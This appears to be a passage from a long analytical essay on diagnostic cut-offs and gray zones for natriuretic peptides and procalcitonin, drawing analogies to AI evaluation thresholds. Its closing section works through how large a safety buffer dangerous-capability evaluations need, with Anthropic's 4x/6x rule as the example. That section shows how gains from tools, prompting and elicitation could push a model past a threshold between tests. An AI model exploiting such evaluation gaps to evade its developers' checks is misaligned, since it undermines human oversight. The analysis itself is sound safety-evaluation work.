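The indeterminate zone for BNP has no agreed limits. Castiglione and colleagues reprint a European proposal that ends it at 400 instead of 500, and Shinkins and colleagues list a different pair of limits. In 2006, Coste, Pouchot and Patrick Jourdain derived a zone by applying Coste and Pouchot's gray-zone method to patients with acute breathlessness. Unlike round numbers such as 100 and 500, limits derived this way are based on a stated prior and stated targets. In the emergency review, results below 100 have a likelihood ratio of 0.13. If 44% of patients have heart failure, a patient with a "negative" test still has a 9% chance of it, which is low enough for a doctor whose target is 10% but much too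 high for one whose target is 2%. The patient with a BNP of 300 falls in the zone under all the published limits.

Gao, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Heart Failure Probability and Early Outcomes of Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19*, sorted 402 intensive-care patients by the ICON cut-offs and followed them for 30 days. Of the 170 patients below the zone, 16.5% died, compared with 25% of the 80 in it and 40.8% of the 152 above it. After the researchers adjusted for age and several blood tests, patients in the zone were no more likely to die than those below it (odds ratio 1.01), and only patients above it still had a clearly higher risk. The study is weak evidence about ordinary breathless patients, because its patients were all critically ill with one infection and it used the NT-proBNP result in place of a proper diagnosis of heart failure.

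In the ICON data, NT-proBNP was the best predictor of how patients fared, whether or not they had heart failure. The ICON researchers argued that a breathless patient cannot have a "false positive" result, because a raised level always deserves an explanation. That goes too far when the doctor is deciding whether to give heart failure drugs. But if further tests rule out heart failure in the 70-year-old, the doctor still has to find out why the level is 600.

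### Why a low result means less in old age

Perez Vicencio, Doudesis and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning to optimize the diagnostic performance of natriuretic peptides*, regrouped the same 10,369 patients into narrower age bands. A result below 300 correctly ruled out heart failure 98.9% of the time in patients under 50, but 88.7% of the time in those aged 80 or over. Such results were also rarer with age. Only 8.7% of the older group had one, compared with 73% of the younger group.

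A result below 300 is less reliable for ruling out acute heart failure in old people, even though the test's sensitivity rises with age, from 95% to 98.4%. Out of every 1,000 patients tested under the age of 50, about 160 have acute heart failure, and about 8 of those have a result below 300. Out of every 1,000 aged 80 or over, about 585 have it, and 9 or 10 of those have a result below 300. The number of missed cases therefore barely changes, but the number of people correctly cleared falls from about 720 to under 80, because most old people without heart failure also have levels above 300. The median among all patients aged 80 or over was 3,136, against 64 in those under 50.

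Besides age, previous heart failure and obesity also make a low result less reliable. Lee and colleagues found that it was right only 79% of the time in patients who had had heart failure before, and 90% of the time in obese patients. They also looked for a better fixed cut-off. At 100 pg/ml, a negative result would be right about 98% of the time, but only 18% of patients had a result that low, compared with 30% below 300 pg/ml.

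The same could happen with an AI evaluation that has a fixed alert threshold. If each new generation of models is more likely than the last to have a dangerous ability, the same score below the threshold leaves a higher chance that the model has it, even if the evaluation still catches the same share of dangerous models.

For old patients, it is fairer to compare the test with how well doctors diagnose without it than with perfection. *Usefulness of B Natriuretic Peptides and Procalcitonin in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 256 elderly patients, with an average age of 81, in whom the emergency department's diagnosis was wrong or uncertain 45% of the time.

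### CoDE-HF: a probability from several measurements

A cut-off puts results of 310 and 890 in the same category and leaves out nearly everything else about the patient. Lee and colleagues built a tool called CoDE-HF (Collaboration for the Diagnosis and Evaluation of Heart Failure) that combines the exact NT-proBNP level with the patient's age, kidney function, hemoglobin, body mass index, heart rate, blood pressure, any swelling from fluid, and any chronic obstructive lung disease or coronary heart disease. It gives the estimated probability of acute heart failure as a number from 0 to 100.

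The researchers tried four kinds of statistical model and chose XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. They made separate versions for patients with and without previous heart failure, because 73% of patients with previous heart failure turned out to have acute heart failure, compared with 29% of those without. They split the data into ten parts and scored the patients in each part with a model trained on the other nine, so that no patient was scored by a model trained on their own data. They also left out one whole study at a time during training and tested the model on that study.

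Such a tool can be judged by its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), where a perfect score is 0. CoDE-HF scored 0.130 in patients with previous heart failure and 0.099 in those without. Giving every patient the average probability for their group would score about 0.20 in either group.

CoDE-HF still has an indeterminate zone. The researchers chose a low score below which at least 98% of patients would not have acute heart failure, and a high score above which at least 75% would. They also set minimum levels of sensitivity and specificity. The next table compares the two approaches at either end of the age range, using the results of Perez Vicencio and colleagues. The last column shows the patients who were neither ruled out nor ruled in, calculated by subtraction.

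| | Ruled out | Correct when ruled out | Ruled in | Correct when ruled in | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, fixed cut-offs | 73% | 98.9% | 24% | 62% | 3% |
| Under 50, CoDE-HF | 72% | 99.5% | 11% | 82% | 17% |
| 80 and over, fixed cut-offs | 9% | 88.7% | 63% | 80% | 28% |
| 80 and over, CoDE-HF | 4% | 98.1% | 53% | 83% | 42% |

CoDE-HF is right more often in every row, but it classifies fewer patients. Among patients aged 80 and over, it rules out half as many as the fixed cut-offs do and leaves 42% indeterminate. Part of its advantage comes from not classifying patients whom the fixed cut-offs classify badly.

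The CoDE-HF score also separates patients better than NT-proBNP alone. Among patients aged 80 or over, a randomly chosen patient with acute heart failure has a higher NT-proBNP level than a randomly chosen patient without it 80% of the time, and a higher CoDE-HF score 88% of the time. Among patients under 50, the figures are 95% and 97%, so the score's extra measurements add little in this group, which NT-proBNP alone already separates well.

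The comparison probably makes CoDE-HF look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose its two scores using the same patients they then used to compare it with the older cut-offs. Perez Vicencio and colleagues say that their findings need validation. CoDE-HF's best feature may be that it gives doctors a probability they can compare with their own thresholds for testing and treating, which they can't do with a result of "in the gray zone".

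### The same blood in two machines

All of this assumes that 300 pg/ml means the same thing in every laboratory. Researchers set the NT-proBNP cut-offs using Roche's Elecsys test. Belkin and colleagues tested blood from their 1,400 Swiss patients with both Elecsys and a newer test, Beckman Coulter's Access. The two tests use antibodies that attach to different parts of the NT-proBNP molecule.

Access usually gave higher readings than Elecsys, with a median of 2,087 compared with 1,568. With the standard cut-offs, Access ruled out heart failure in 18.7% of patients and Elecsys in 26.3%, while Access ruled it in for 58.1% and Elecsys for 52.1%. The two tests put 85.3% of patients in the same category. Another 14.1% were indeterminate on one test but not the other. Only 0.6%, or about eight people, were ruled out by one test and ruled in by the other.

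The gap was widest around the rule-out cut-off. At an Elecsys reading of 300, Access read about 50% higher, or 450. These are the rule-out and rule-in cut-offs for a patient younger than 50, so switching machines can move such a patient across the entire zone. The 70-year-old with 600 on Elecsys would probably have between 790 and 900 on Access, still in the zone but close to the top.

Repeating the test would not help, because the difference between the two machines is systematic. Repeated measurements on the same machine vary little, typically by 2–3% for Elecsys and 3–8% for Access. The remedy is to give each test its own cut-offs. On these figures, the Access equivalent of 300 would be around 450, although another study would have to confirm that. Access was nearly as good as Elecsys at telling patients with and without heart failure apart (91.4% against 92.2% on the same random-pair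 measure). The study's design may explain part of that small gap, because the doctors who settled the final diagnoses in Zurich could see the Elecsys result. The study also left out patients whose diagnosis remained unclear, who are presumably among the hardest to classify.

An AI developer has the same problem after replacing an evaluation or giving models better tools during the test. The developer can compare new scores with the old alert threshold only after running both versions on the same models and working out how the scores correspond.

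### What current guidelines advise

The cut-offs used in emergency care have hardly changed. *The Clinical Value of NT-proBNP, sST2, and Galectin-3*, a 2026 review, still gives 100 for BNP and 300 for NT-proBNP to rule heart failure out, and 450, 900 and 1,800 to rule it in. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) published new heart failure guidelines on August 28, 2026. They replace the term "acute heart failure" with "decompensated heart failure", but none of the 39 new recommendations listed by Guideline Central (2026) sets a peptide cut-off. American guidelines leave more to the doctor because they require no single cut-off, though 300 is common in acute cases, according to *Global Convergence and Divergence in Clinical Practice Guidelines for Heart Failure*.

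The new European thresholds are for chronic heart failure, which is usually first detected in general practice. *Heart failure beyond cardiology*, a commentary on the guideline for general practitioners, reports thresholds of 125 for patients under 50, 250 for those aged 50 to 74, and 500 for those 75 and over. Heart failure is more likely above these thresholds, but a lower result does not rule it out. Dutch general practitioners use 125 at every age, and British guidance refers patients to a specialist from 400. A 78-year-old with symptoms and a result of 300 is therefore above the Dutch threshold but below the British one. The commentary calls a threshold "a service rule", which seems right, because a higher one means fewer scans and referrals but a longer wait for diagnosis for some patients with heart failure.

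Doctors usually follow up a result in the zone by examining the patient more closely and ordering an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. With troponin, a blood test for heart attacks, they more often repeat the test a few hours later. In the Swiss data, doctors saw swollen neck veins on examination, a sign of fluid backing up behind the heart, in 42% of patients with acute heart failure and 7% of those without, a likelihood ratio of 6. If these percentages also hold for patients in the zone, finding the sign in the 70-year-old would raise the chance of heart failure from about 30% to about 72%, while not finding it would lower the chance only to about 21%.

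The echocardiogram is more informative, but its best-known measurement, the ejection fraction, does not settle the diagnosis either. The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the main pumping chamber that the heart pushes out with each beat. Belkin and colleagues had this measurement for 468 patients with acute heart failure, and 225 of them (48%) had an ejection fraction of 50% or higher, which is roughly normal. These patients have heart failure with preserved ejection fraction, in which the heart typically fills poorly because it is stiff. The American College of Cardiology released new advice on diagnosing and treating this form on July 23, 2026. Januzzi, who co-wrote the advice, discusses it in *ACC Expert Consensus Decision Pathway Updates HFpEF Definition, Diagnosis & Treatment* (2026).

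The same form of heart failure also makes the rule-out cut-off less reliable, because many of these patients have normal peptide levels even when a catheter in the heart shows that the pressure there is too high. An international definition of heart failure, revised in 2026, now bases the diagnosis on several features together rather than on any single test. *The second universal definition of heart failure (2026). What's new?* concludes that a normal peptide level is not enough reason to stop investigating a breathless, obese patient whose other findings point to heart failure.

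## Tying procalcitonin bands to antibiotic decisions

Natriuretic peptide cut-offs sort patients, and doctors decide what to do next. Procalcitonin, a blood test for bacterial infection, also has result bands, but each comes with advice about antibiotics. In a Swiss trial, doctors mostly followed the advice, and patients spent about three fewer days on antibiotics. In an American trial with the same thresholds, doctors followed the advice less often, and antibiotic use did not fall. Adherence explains part of the difference in antibiotic use between the trials, but probably not most of it.

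### What the test can distinguish

Procalcitonin is a protein that various cells release into the blood during inflammation. Healthy people have very little of it, according to *Clinical effectiveness of procalcitonin‐ or C‐reactive protein‐guided antibiotic discontinuation protocols*, a 2026 review. The level typically rises in bacterial infections but not in viral ones. Doctors often can't tell the two apart by examining a patient with a chest infection, so many patients with a virus get antibiotics, which don't work against viruses.

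Procalcitonin only partly separates bacterial from viral pneumonia. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Procalcitonin upon Emergency Department Admission during SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, half of the pneumonia patients with laboratory-proven bacteria had levels below the cut-off of 0.5 micrograms per liter (µg/l), and 36% of those with a virus had levels above it. A result above the cut-off therefore had a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. Also counting doctors' clinical diagnoses of bacterial pneumonia raised the ratio to 2.5, which is still weak evidence.

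Procalcitonin can also be slightly raised in acute heart failure without infection. *Low-Level Elevations of Procalcitonin Are Associated with Increased Mortality* (Darche, Biener and colleagues, 2021) covers 312 patients who came to a Heidelberg emergency department short of breath. Procalcitonin averaged 0.10 µg/l in the 125 patients who had acute heart failure without infection, and 0.39 µg/l in the 14 who had acute heart failure and an infection. Values in the first group varied so much that at least one must have been well above 0.25 µg/l, the level at which doctors usually start antibiotics.

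Uninfected heart failure patients with procalcitonin above 0.08 µg/l were more likely to die within 120 days. The study was small, and the researchers chose the 0.08 cutoff using the same patients, so the result probably exaggerates the difference. Still, while a level of 0.15 is a reason to withhold antibiotics from a breathless patient, it doesn't show that the patient is safe.

### The bands and their advice

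In *Impact of adherence to procalcitonin antibiotic prescribing guideline recommendations*, Malley, Yabes and colleagues (2023) set out the usual scheme for chest infections. The scheme uses the same cut-offs as earlier trials and the US Food and Drug Administration's approval.

| Procalcitonin (µg/l) | Advice on antibiotics |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Strongly discouraged |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Discouraged |
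| Above 0.25, up to 0.5 | Recommended |
| Above 0.5 | Strongly recommended |

Every procalcitonin result falls in a band that comes with advice. Only the limit at 0.25 changes whether the advice is to give antibiotics. The limits at 0.1 and 0.5 change how strong the advice is, meaning how much contrary evidence a doctor should need before departing from it.

The scheme still hides an indeterminate zone. *The Role of Biomarkers in Influenza and COVID-19 Community-Acquired Pneumonia in Adults* summarizes several studies as showing that bacterial infection is likely above 0.25 and unlikely below 0.1. By that reading, a result between 0.1 and 0.25 doesn't show whether a patient has a bacterial infection, so "discouraged" is a default for antibiotic use when the patient's condition is unknown.

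A separate scheme with higher limits applies to suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. *Procalcitonin testing combined with NEWS2 evaluation compared with usual care* (Todd, Euden and colleagues, 2026) divided results into below 0.5, 0.5 to 1.9, and 2 or more. A result of 0.4 is therefore in the lowest band for sepsis, but it is a reason to give antibiotics in the scheme for chest infections.

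The two schemes are compatible because they guide different decisions. The chest scheme helps a doctor decide whether to treat at all, while the sepsis scheme is combined with NEWS2, a score based on vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure, to help decide how urgently to treat. High-risk patients should get antibiotics within one hour and medium-risk patients within three. For low-risk patients, the doctor examines them before deciding. NEWS2 alone classed 1,944 patients in the procalcitonin group as high risk. Adding procalcitonin moved more than half of them to a less urgent category, 641 to medium risk and 479 to low risk.

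### Measuring again and overruling the result

Two rules deal with patients for whom the advice might be wrong, and one is to repeat the test. In *Role of biomarkers in the management of antibiotic therapy*, an expert panel suggested withholding antibiotics from adults who had caught a chest infection outside hospital if their procalcitonin was below 0.25 µg/l. If the doctor still strongly suspects a bacterial infection, the panel recommended measuring procalcitonin again after six hours and reconsidering treatment in light of any new findings.

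A second test helps here because procalcitonin rises quickly in a bacterial infection. A patient who arrives early in the infection may have a low level that climbs within hours, so a level that stays low is better evidence against a bacterial infection than a single low result. The panel did not extend the rule to infections caught in hospital because it found too little data on them.

The other rule lets the doctor overrule a low result when the patient is very ill. Malley and colleagues sorted patients by how hard it would be to withhold antibiotics. They counted a patient as high risk if a chest image showed a new shadow, or if the patient had more than one warning sign, such as low oxygen, abnormal vital signs, advanced age or serious long-term illness. A doctor who gives such a patient antibiotics at a procalcitonin level of 0.2 has a good reason for going against the band.

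Together, these rules make the default depend on how much harm waiting could do. A stable patient can usually wait six hours for another test. A patient in shock, whose blood pressure has fallen dangerously low, may die in that time and should be treated at a much lower probability of infection, like the unstable tuberculosis patient described earlier. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guidelines (2026) apply this principle without using procalcitonin results. The table shows when they advise giving antibiotics or other antimicrobials.

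| | With shock | Without shock |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis probable or definite | At once, ideally within 1 hour | At once, ideally within 1 hour |
| Sepsis possible | At once, ideally within 1 hour | Investigate quickly, and treat within 3 hours if concern remains |
| Infection unlikely | – | Hold off and monitor closely |

When sepsis is only possible, the doctor has time to investigate before giving antibiotics if the patient is not in shock. The panel rated the evidence for all of this timing advice as very low in certainty, so the advice rests largely on judgment about whether it would be worse to delay antibiotics or to give them unnecessarily.

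### Four trials

ProHOSP (2009) and ProACT (2018) used the chest-infection thresholds to guide both starting and stopping antibiotics. ADAPT-Sepsis used daily tests to guide stopping only. PRONTO, the trial by Todd and colleagues, used a single early test to guide starting.

| Trial | Patients | Antibiotics with procalcitonin, compared with control group | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProHOSP | 1,359 | About 3 days fewer | 79% |
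| ProACT | 1,656 | No significant fall | 65% |
| ADAPT-Sepsis | 2,760 in three groups | 9.8 days, compared with 10.7 | – |
| PRONTO | 7,667 | 48.4% treated within 3 hours, compared with 48.2% | 46% |

According to *Prohormones for prediction of adverse medical outcome in community-acquired pneumonia*, ProHOSP recruited patients at six hospitals in northern Switzerland between October 2006 and March 2008. Doctors in the control group had to follow ordinary prescribing guidelines and did not see procalcitonin results. The trial's protocol, *Procalcitonin guided antibiotic therapy and hospitalization*, required the hospitals to reassess every patient on days 3, 5 and 7. The figure of three fewer days comes from a table of trials in *Procalcitonin-guided antibiotic therapy for septic patients in the surgical intensive care unit*.

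*Time-Updated Phenotypic Guidance of Corticosteroids and Antibiotics in COPD* gives more detail on the ProHOSP patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. Among those with a flare-up, the share who got antibiotics fell from 69.9% to 48.7%, and doctors overruled the protocol in only 10.4% of cases. Deaths, readmissions and intensive care admissions did not differ between the groups, in these patients or in the whole trial.

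ProACT took place in 14 American hospitals. The researchers gave doctors the procalcitonin results and the advice for each of the four bands, and sent patients home with a letter for their primary care doctor. In the first month, patients in the procalcitonin group took antibiotics for about as long as those under usual care, who averaged 4.3 days.

ADAPT-Sepsis enrolled British patients in critical care who had just started intravenous antibiotics for suspected sepsis. One group had daily procalcitonin tests and another had daily tests for C-reactive protein (CRP), an older marker of inflammation. The trial concealed each patient's group from staff, according to *Cost-effectiveness of procalcitonin-guided antibiotic duration for hospitalized patients with sepsis*. Procalcitonin testing shortened antibiotic treatment by about 0.9 days, and CRP testing made no difference to its length.

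The ADAPT-Sepsis trial is weaker evidence of safety than its conclusion implies. *A Practical Guide to the Roles of Procalcitonin Measurement* reports that 20.9% of patients in the procalcitonin group died within 28 days, compared with 19.4% under standard care. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 5.4 percentage points, which is a generous margin for one less day of antibiotics. The result was compatible with anything from 2.2 points fewer deaths to 5.3 points more, so procalcitonin only just stayed within that margin.

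The PRONTO trial ran in 20 emergency departments in England and Wales from 2020 to 2023. The procalcitonin test made no difference to how many patients got intravenous antibiotics within three hours, or to how many days they spent on antibiotics. But 13.6% of patients in the procalcitonin group died within 28 days, compared with 16.6% under usual care. Nobody knows why, but mortality was lower even among patients who turned out to have no infection, so better use of antibiotics can't be the whole explanation.

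The mortality result may be real, but it needs confirmation. Staff knew which patients had the test, and after random assignment, one patient in five withdrew or never consented. The gap shrank from 3.1 to 2.4 points when the researchers adjusted for age, gender and other illnesses. They also argue that the benefit was larger where doctors followed the algorithm, but this is weaker evidence of a true effect than it seems, because their method attributes the difference between the whole groups to the patients whose doctors complied. A stricter definition of compliance leaves fewer such patients, which raises the estimated benefit for each one, whatever caused the difference.

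### How much adherence explains

Malley and colleagues ran a simulation to test whether ProACT would have succeeded if doctors had followed the advice more often. They randomly selected patients in the procalcitonin group who had received antibiotics despite a low result, picking enough to reach a chosen adherence rate, and set these patients' antibiotic use to zero for the times when their level was low. They then compared the altered group with the real control group, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each rate.

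At 65% adherence, close to the real figure, the simulated saving was 0.2 days of antibiotics and could easily have been chance. The saving became statistically significant at 84% adherence, where patients took antibiotics for 3.7 days instead of 4.3. Perfect adherence in hospital would have saved 0.9 days, but perfect adherence in the emergency department alone would have saved only 0.3, because doctors on the wards could still prescribe. None of the ProACT hospitals reached 84% (their adherence ranged from 39.5% to 83.3%), and neither did ProHOSP.

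These figures also suggest that adherence in hospital was not the main reason the two trials differed. ProHOSP's doctors followed the advice 79% of the time and saved about three days of antibiotics per patient, while the simulated ProACT saves half a day at 80% adherence. ProACT had much less unnecessary treatment to remove, because its American patients were already taking antibiotics for only 4.3 days on average. Saving three days would have meant cutting their use by 70%.

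Prescribing after discharge may explain another part of the gap. In ProACT, doctors initially withheld antibiotics from 469 patients with low results, but 172 of them (37%) got antibiotics after discharge. If nobody had reversed these decisions, the simulated saving would have been 1.7 days, almost twice the effect of perfect adherence in hospital. The letter to the primary care doctor evidently was not enough to prevent these reversals. Primary care doctors could not check whether procalcitonin had risen since, because American regulators have approved the test only for hospital use.

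Perfect adherence is not a sensible goal. Of the 218 patients who got antibiotics in the emergency department despite a low result, 65 (30%) were at high risk and only 17 (8%) had no warning signs. If 30% of all departures from the advice involved high-risk patients, and doctors rightly overruled the test for them, adherence could reach at most about 90%, not far above the 84% that ProACT needed. The simulation also assumes that withholding antibiotics would have harmed no one, which is most doubtful for the high-risk patients.

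Low adherence is an even less convincing explanation for PRONTO's result. Doctors saw the procalcitonin result for 63.5% of patients and agreed with the resulting advice for 46%. If agreeing had changed many prescriptions, prescribing should have fallen visibly. The results are compatible with a fall of at most 2.6 percentage points overall, or about 5 or 6 points among patients whose doctors agreed with the advice. Many of these doctors had probably already planned to do what the algorithm recommended. The researchers had expected 90% of patients under usual care to get intravenous antibiotics within three hours, but prescribing habits had changed and only 48% did.

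Two smaller studies of stopping rules again suggest that adherence matters. In *Impact of Complying with a Procalcitonin-Guided Stopping Rule*, a study of 112 intensive care patients with sepsis, doctors complied with the rule in 54% of cases. Patients received antibiotics for a median of 5 days when doctors complied and 7 when they did not. Doctors may have followed the rule more readily in patients who were already recovering, which would explain some of the difference.

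The better evidence is *Biomarker guided antibiotic stewardship in community acquired pneumonia*, a randomized trial of 468 patients in three Dutch hospitals. The researchers told doctors what the algorithm advised instead of only making test results available. Median treatment lasted 7 days under standard care, 5.5 with procalcitonin and 4 with CRP. CRP had made no difference in ADAPT-Sepsis, where the patients were much sicker, so the active advice may have mattered more than the choice of marker. The shorter courses may have had a drawback, because 35 patients in the procalcitonin group needed new antibiotics within 30 days, compared with 24 under standard care.

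A band changes outcomes only if people take the action attached to it and would otherwise have done something else. The same conditions apply to the default safeguards that an AI developer attaches to a warning level.

### What current guidelines recommend

The newest sepsis guidelines treat starting and stopping antibiotics differently. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests that doctors use clinical evaluation alone, without procalcitonin, to decide whether to start antibiotics, and warns against ruling sepsis in or out with any single test. When the source of infection is under control but the best length of treatment is unclear, it suggests using procalcitonin together with clinical evaluation to decide when to stop. The German *S3 guideline on sepsis* (2025) goes further and strongly recommends using the test to limit treatment, except in infections that need a long course.

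In 2021, the Campaign gave the same advice about starting antibiotics, and *Use of procalcitonin in therapeutic decisions in the pediatric intensive care unit* explains the reasoning. In a pooled analysis, a cut-off of 1.1 µg/l identified sepsis with a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 79%. If 40% of the patients tested have sepsis, a patient with a result below that cut-off still has a 16% chance of having it. Few doctors would withhold antibiotics at that probability when a delay could kill the patient.

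The test is better suited to stopping antibiotics than to starting them. Levels vary so much between patients that no fixed cut-off works well for everyone, but after several days of treatment a doctor can compare a patient's level with that patient's own peak. In the French trial PRORATA, doctors could stop antibiotics once the level was below 0.5 µg/l or had fallen far enough from its peak. *Antibiotic De-Escalation in the Intensive Care Unit* reports that patients managed this way had 14.3 days without antibiotics in the first four weeks, compared with 11.6 under usual care. A mistake is also easier to correct at this stage, because the patient has already had some treatment and staff can restart it if the infection returns.

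Pneumonia guidelines are similarly cautious about using procalcitonin to decide whether to start antibiotics. American guidance is to start them when doctors suspect pneumonia, whatever the first procalcitonin level, because no cut-off reliably separates bacterial cases from others. The American Thoracic Society's latest update, summarized in ContagionLive's *2025 American Thoracic Society Clinical Practice Guideline Updates* (2025), recommends more selective prescribing and shorter courses for stable patients.

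In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells hospitals to start antibiotics within four hours of a pneumonia patient's arrival. NICE's *Pneumonia* suggests measuring CRP or procalcitonin three or four days later, but only if doctors are worried that the treatment is failing. A high level is a reason to call in a senior doctor. For adults who caught pneumonia outside hospital, the guideline's default is to stop antibiotics after five days unless the patient is unstable or laboratory results indicate a longer course, so a procalcitonin stopping rule could save few days of treatment.

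## Sizing a safety buffer below a dangerous capability

A safety buffer must allow for AI progress between tests. Anthropic published the fullest calculation of this in September 2023, when it designed its warnings to trigger at about one-sixth of the computing power used to train a dangerous model. In the worst case, growth between tests would shrink that sixfold buffer to a factor of 1.5, and a modest improvement in tools or prompting could use up the rest. Anthropic dropped the figure a year later, and neither Google's framework nor the European Union's code of practice specifies a buffer size.

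### The 4x and 6x rule

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy measured the distance between models in effective compute, defined as roughly the computing power it would have taken to train a model without any improvements in training methods. If a company uses the same amount of computing power as before but its methods are twice as efficient, effective compute doubles. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures of general ability, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

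Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during a training run. It also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) and in the tools a model can use. The tests were meant to trigger early, so that a model that only just set off the warning would still need about six times as much effective compute to reach the capability threshold. Anthropic made this buffer larger than the fourfold test interval so that training could continue safely while staff ran the tests.

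Suppose the warning level is at 1 unit of effective compute and the capability threshold is at 6. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model when it is just under 1 unit. No warning goes off, training continues, and the next test comes at almost 4 units. That test sets off the warning, but about 50% more effective compute would take the model over the threshold. In a typical case, the first test above the warning level would come at about 2 units, and the model would reach the threshold at three times that amount.

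The remaining factor of 1.5 in computing may give the testers little time. Computing accumulates at a fairly steady pace during a training run, so a run that takes 60 days to reach 4 units will reach 6 on day 90. If training continues during the tests, the testers have 30 days.

Nobody could confirm that the buffer was 6x without training a model with six times more effective compute and finding out whether it was dangerous. Anthropic wrote only that it had "aimed" for that size. If a test turned out to trigger much too early, the company planned to replace it with a harder one.

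### What better tools and prompting can add

A model can also become more capable after its main training. Someone may give it a web browser, find a better way to phrase requests, or write a program that lets it plan, act and check its own work. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured such improvements by estimating, from published test scores, how much more training compute a model would have needed to score as well without them. Toolformer, for example, was a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On some tests of facts and arithmetic it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times more compute to train, so the gain was at least 20x. Teaching it to use the tools took about 0.1% of its original training compute.

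Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed gave gains of more than 5x, and some gave more than 20x. The table compares gains of different sizes with a 6x buffer. The middle column is for a model that was just below the warning level when Anthropic tested it, and the last column is for the same model at the next test, after training has increased its effective compute fourfold.

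| Later gain from tools and prompting | Just after a test | At the next test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6x below the threshold | 1.5x below |
| 1.5x | 4x below | At the threshold |
| 2x | 3x below | 1.3x above |
| 5x | 1.2x below | 3.3x above |
| 20x | 3.3x above | 13x above |

A 5x gain, which is ordinary in this survey, would therefore use up almost all of the buffer before any further training. With the added growth up to the next test, the model would be well over the threshold. Testers might discover this at the next test if they used the new technique, but by then it would be too late for a warning.

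These figures exaggerate the danger in one respect. Anthropic meant to test its models with close to the best techniques it knew, and its definition of a dangerous model already covered any capability that cheap improvements available at the time could bring out. If the testers asked a model to reason step by step, that technique can't add another 9x later. Only techniques that the testers missed, or that nobody had invented, use up the buffer.

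Two of the survey's estimates are more relevant here because they measure a gain over a system that already used earlier improvements. In one, a model generated many solutions to a math problem and a second model, the verifier, picked the best. Training the verifier to judge each step of the reasoning, instead of only the final answer, helped about as much as another 8x increase in training compute. In the other, better ways of training a coding model and choosing among its attempts were equivalent to an increase of about 6x. Both results come from narrow benchmarks, though, and researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their method does well. Converting gains into compute can also inflate them, because if extra training barely helps on some task, matching even a small improvement would take an enormous amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single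 estimate, and they expect diminishing returns when people combine several improvements.

METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on a wider range of work, using 195 tasks that included programming, fixing servers and answering hard questions. OpenAI's fine-tuning had raised the share of tasks completed from 5% to about 30%. METR then added better tools and a program that generated eight possible actions at each step and chose the most promising. That raised the rate to 38%, a gain of 8 points that could have been due to chance.

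A rough conversion puts those 8 points on the same scale as the buffer. METR found that the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 added about as much as OpenAI's fine-tuning, which METR put at 26 points. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took about 10 times more compute to train than GPT-3.5. If 26 points correspond to 10x, 8 points correspond to about 2x. This is much less than 5x but still more than the 1.5x left in the worst case. METR also had reasons to think its estimate was too low. For instance, it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, and it left many well-known techniques untried.

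Newer models complicate this further because they can do better by working on a problem for longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that a developer would need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of letting a model use 100 times more computing when it answers. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and reward. Epoch AI considers the data behind Ord's estimate limited. The estimate also covers only one part of training, so it can't be compared directly with a 6x buffer.

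An older result from the survey by Davidson and colleagues suggests that the effect can be large. A small coding model that made a million attempts at each problem beat a model that had 100 times its training compute but made a thousand attempts. METR's GPT-4 agents, by contrast, stopped improving before they reached their computing limit. A developer therefore has to find out whether scores are still rising at the limit used in its tests. If they are, a thief with a larger computing budget could get more out of the model than the testers did.

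The room a developer should leave for later gains depends on who can modify the model. If users can reach it only through the developer's own service, the developer can watch what they build and cut off dangerous uses, which Davidson and colleagues suggest could justify a smaller buffer. Once outsiders have the weights, they can keep improving the model for years. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a developer can't simulate everything the whole research community might do with an open model. The developer can only forecast such improvements and keep retesting with the latest methods.

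### The buffer in months

A factor of 1.5 is hard to interpret until it is converted into time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives example growth rates that can be used for this conversion. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, effective compute grows 9x. If two years of that progress happen in one, it grows 81x. Anthropic offers these numbers as an illustration, not a measurement, but they help show how sensitive the buffer is to the pace of progress.

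| | At 9x a year | At 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole buffer (6x) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Interval between tests (4x) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Left in the worst case (1.5x) | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |
| A 2x gain from tools and prompting | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |

If effective compute grows 9x a year, a 2x improvement from better tools and prompting adds the equivalent of nearly four months of ordinary progress at once, when only about two months remain. These figures are based on yearly averages, and effective compute can rise much faster during a large training run, as in the 30-day example.

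Testing every three months preserves more of the buffer than testing only after a fourfold rise in effective compute. At 9x a year, effective compute grows only 1.7x in three months, so the quarterly test comes long before the fourfold rise and leaves at least 3.5x of the buffer instead of 1.5x. At 81x a year, it grows 3x in three months, which leaves 2x. But in October 2024 Anthropic extended the period to six months because quarterly testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. At 9x a year, effective compute grows 3x in six months.

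The buffer also has to leave enough time to run the tests. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had supported a large laboratory trial to measure how much its models help people with biological work. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. A buffer that leaves two months allows time for automated tests but not for a trial of that kind.

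### Measurement error and guard bands

The buffer has to cover growth in a model's abilities between tests, abilities that the testers failed to bring out, and measurement error. Because of measurement error, a model that has reached the warning level may score below it by chance.

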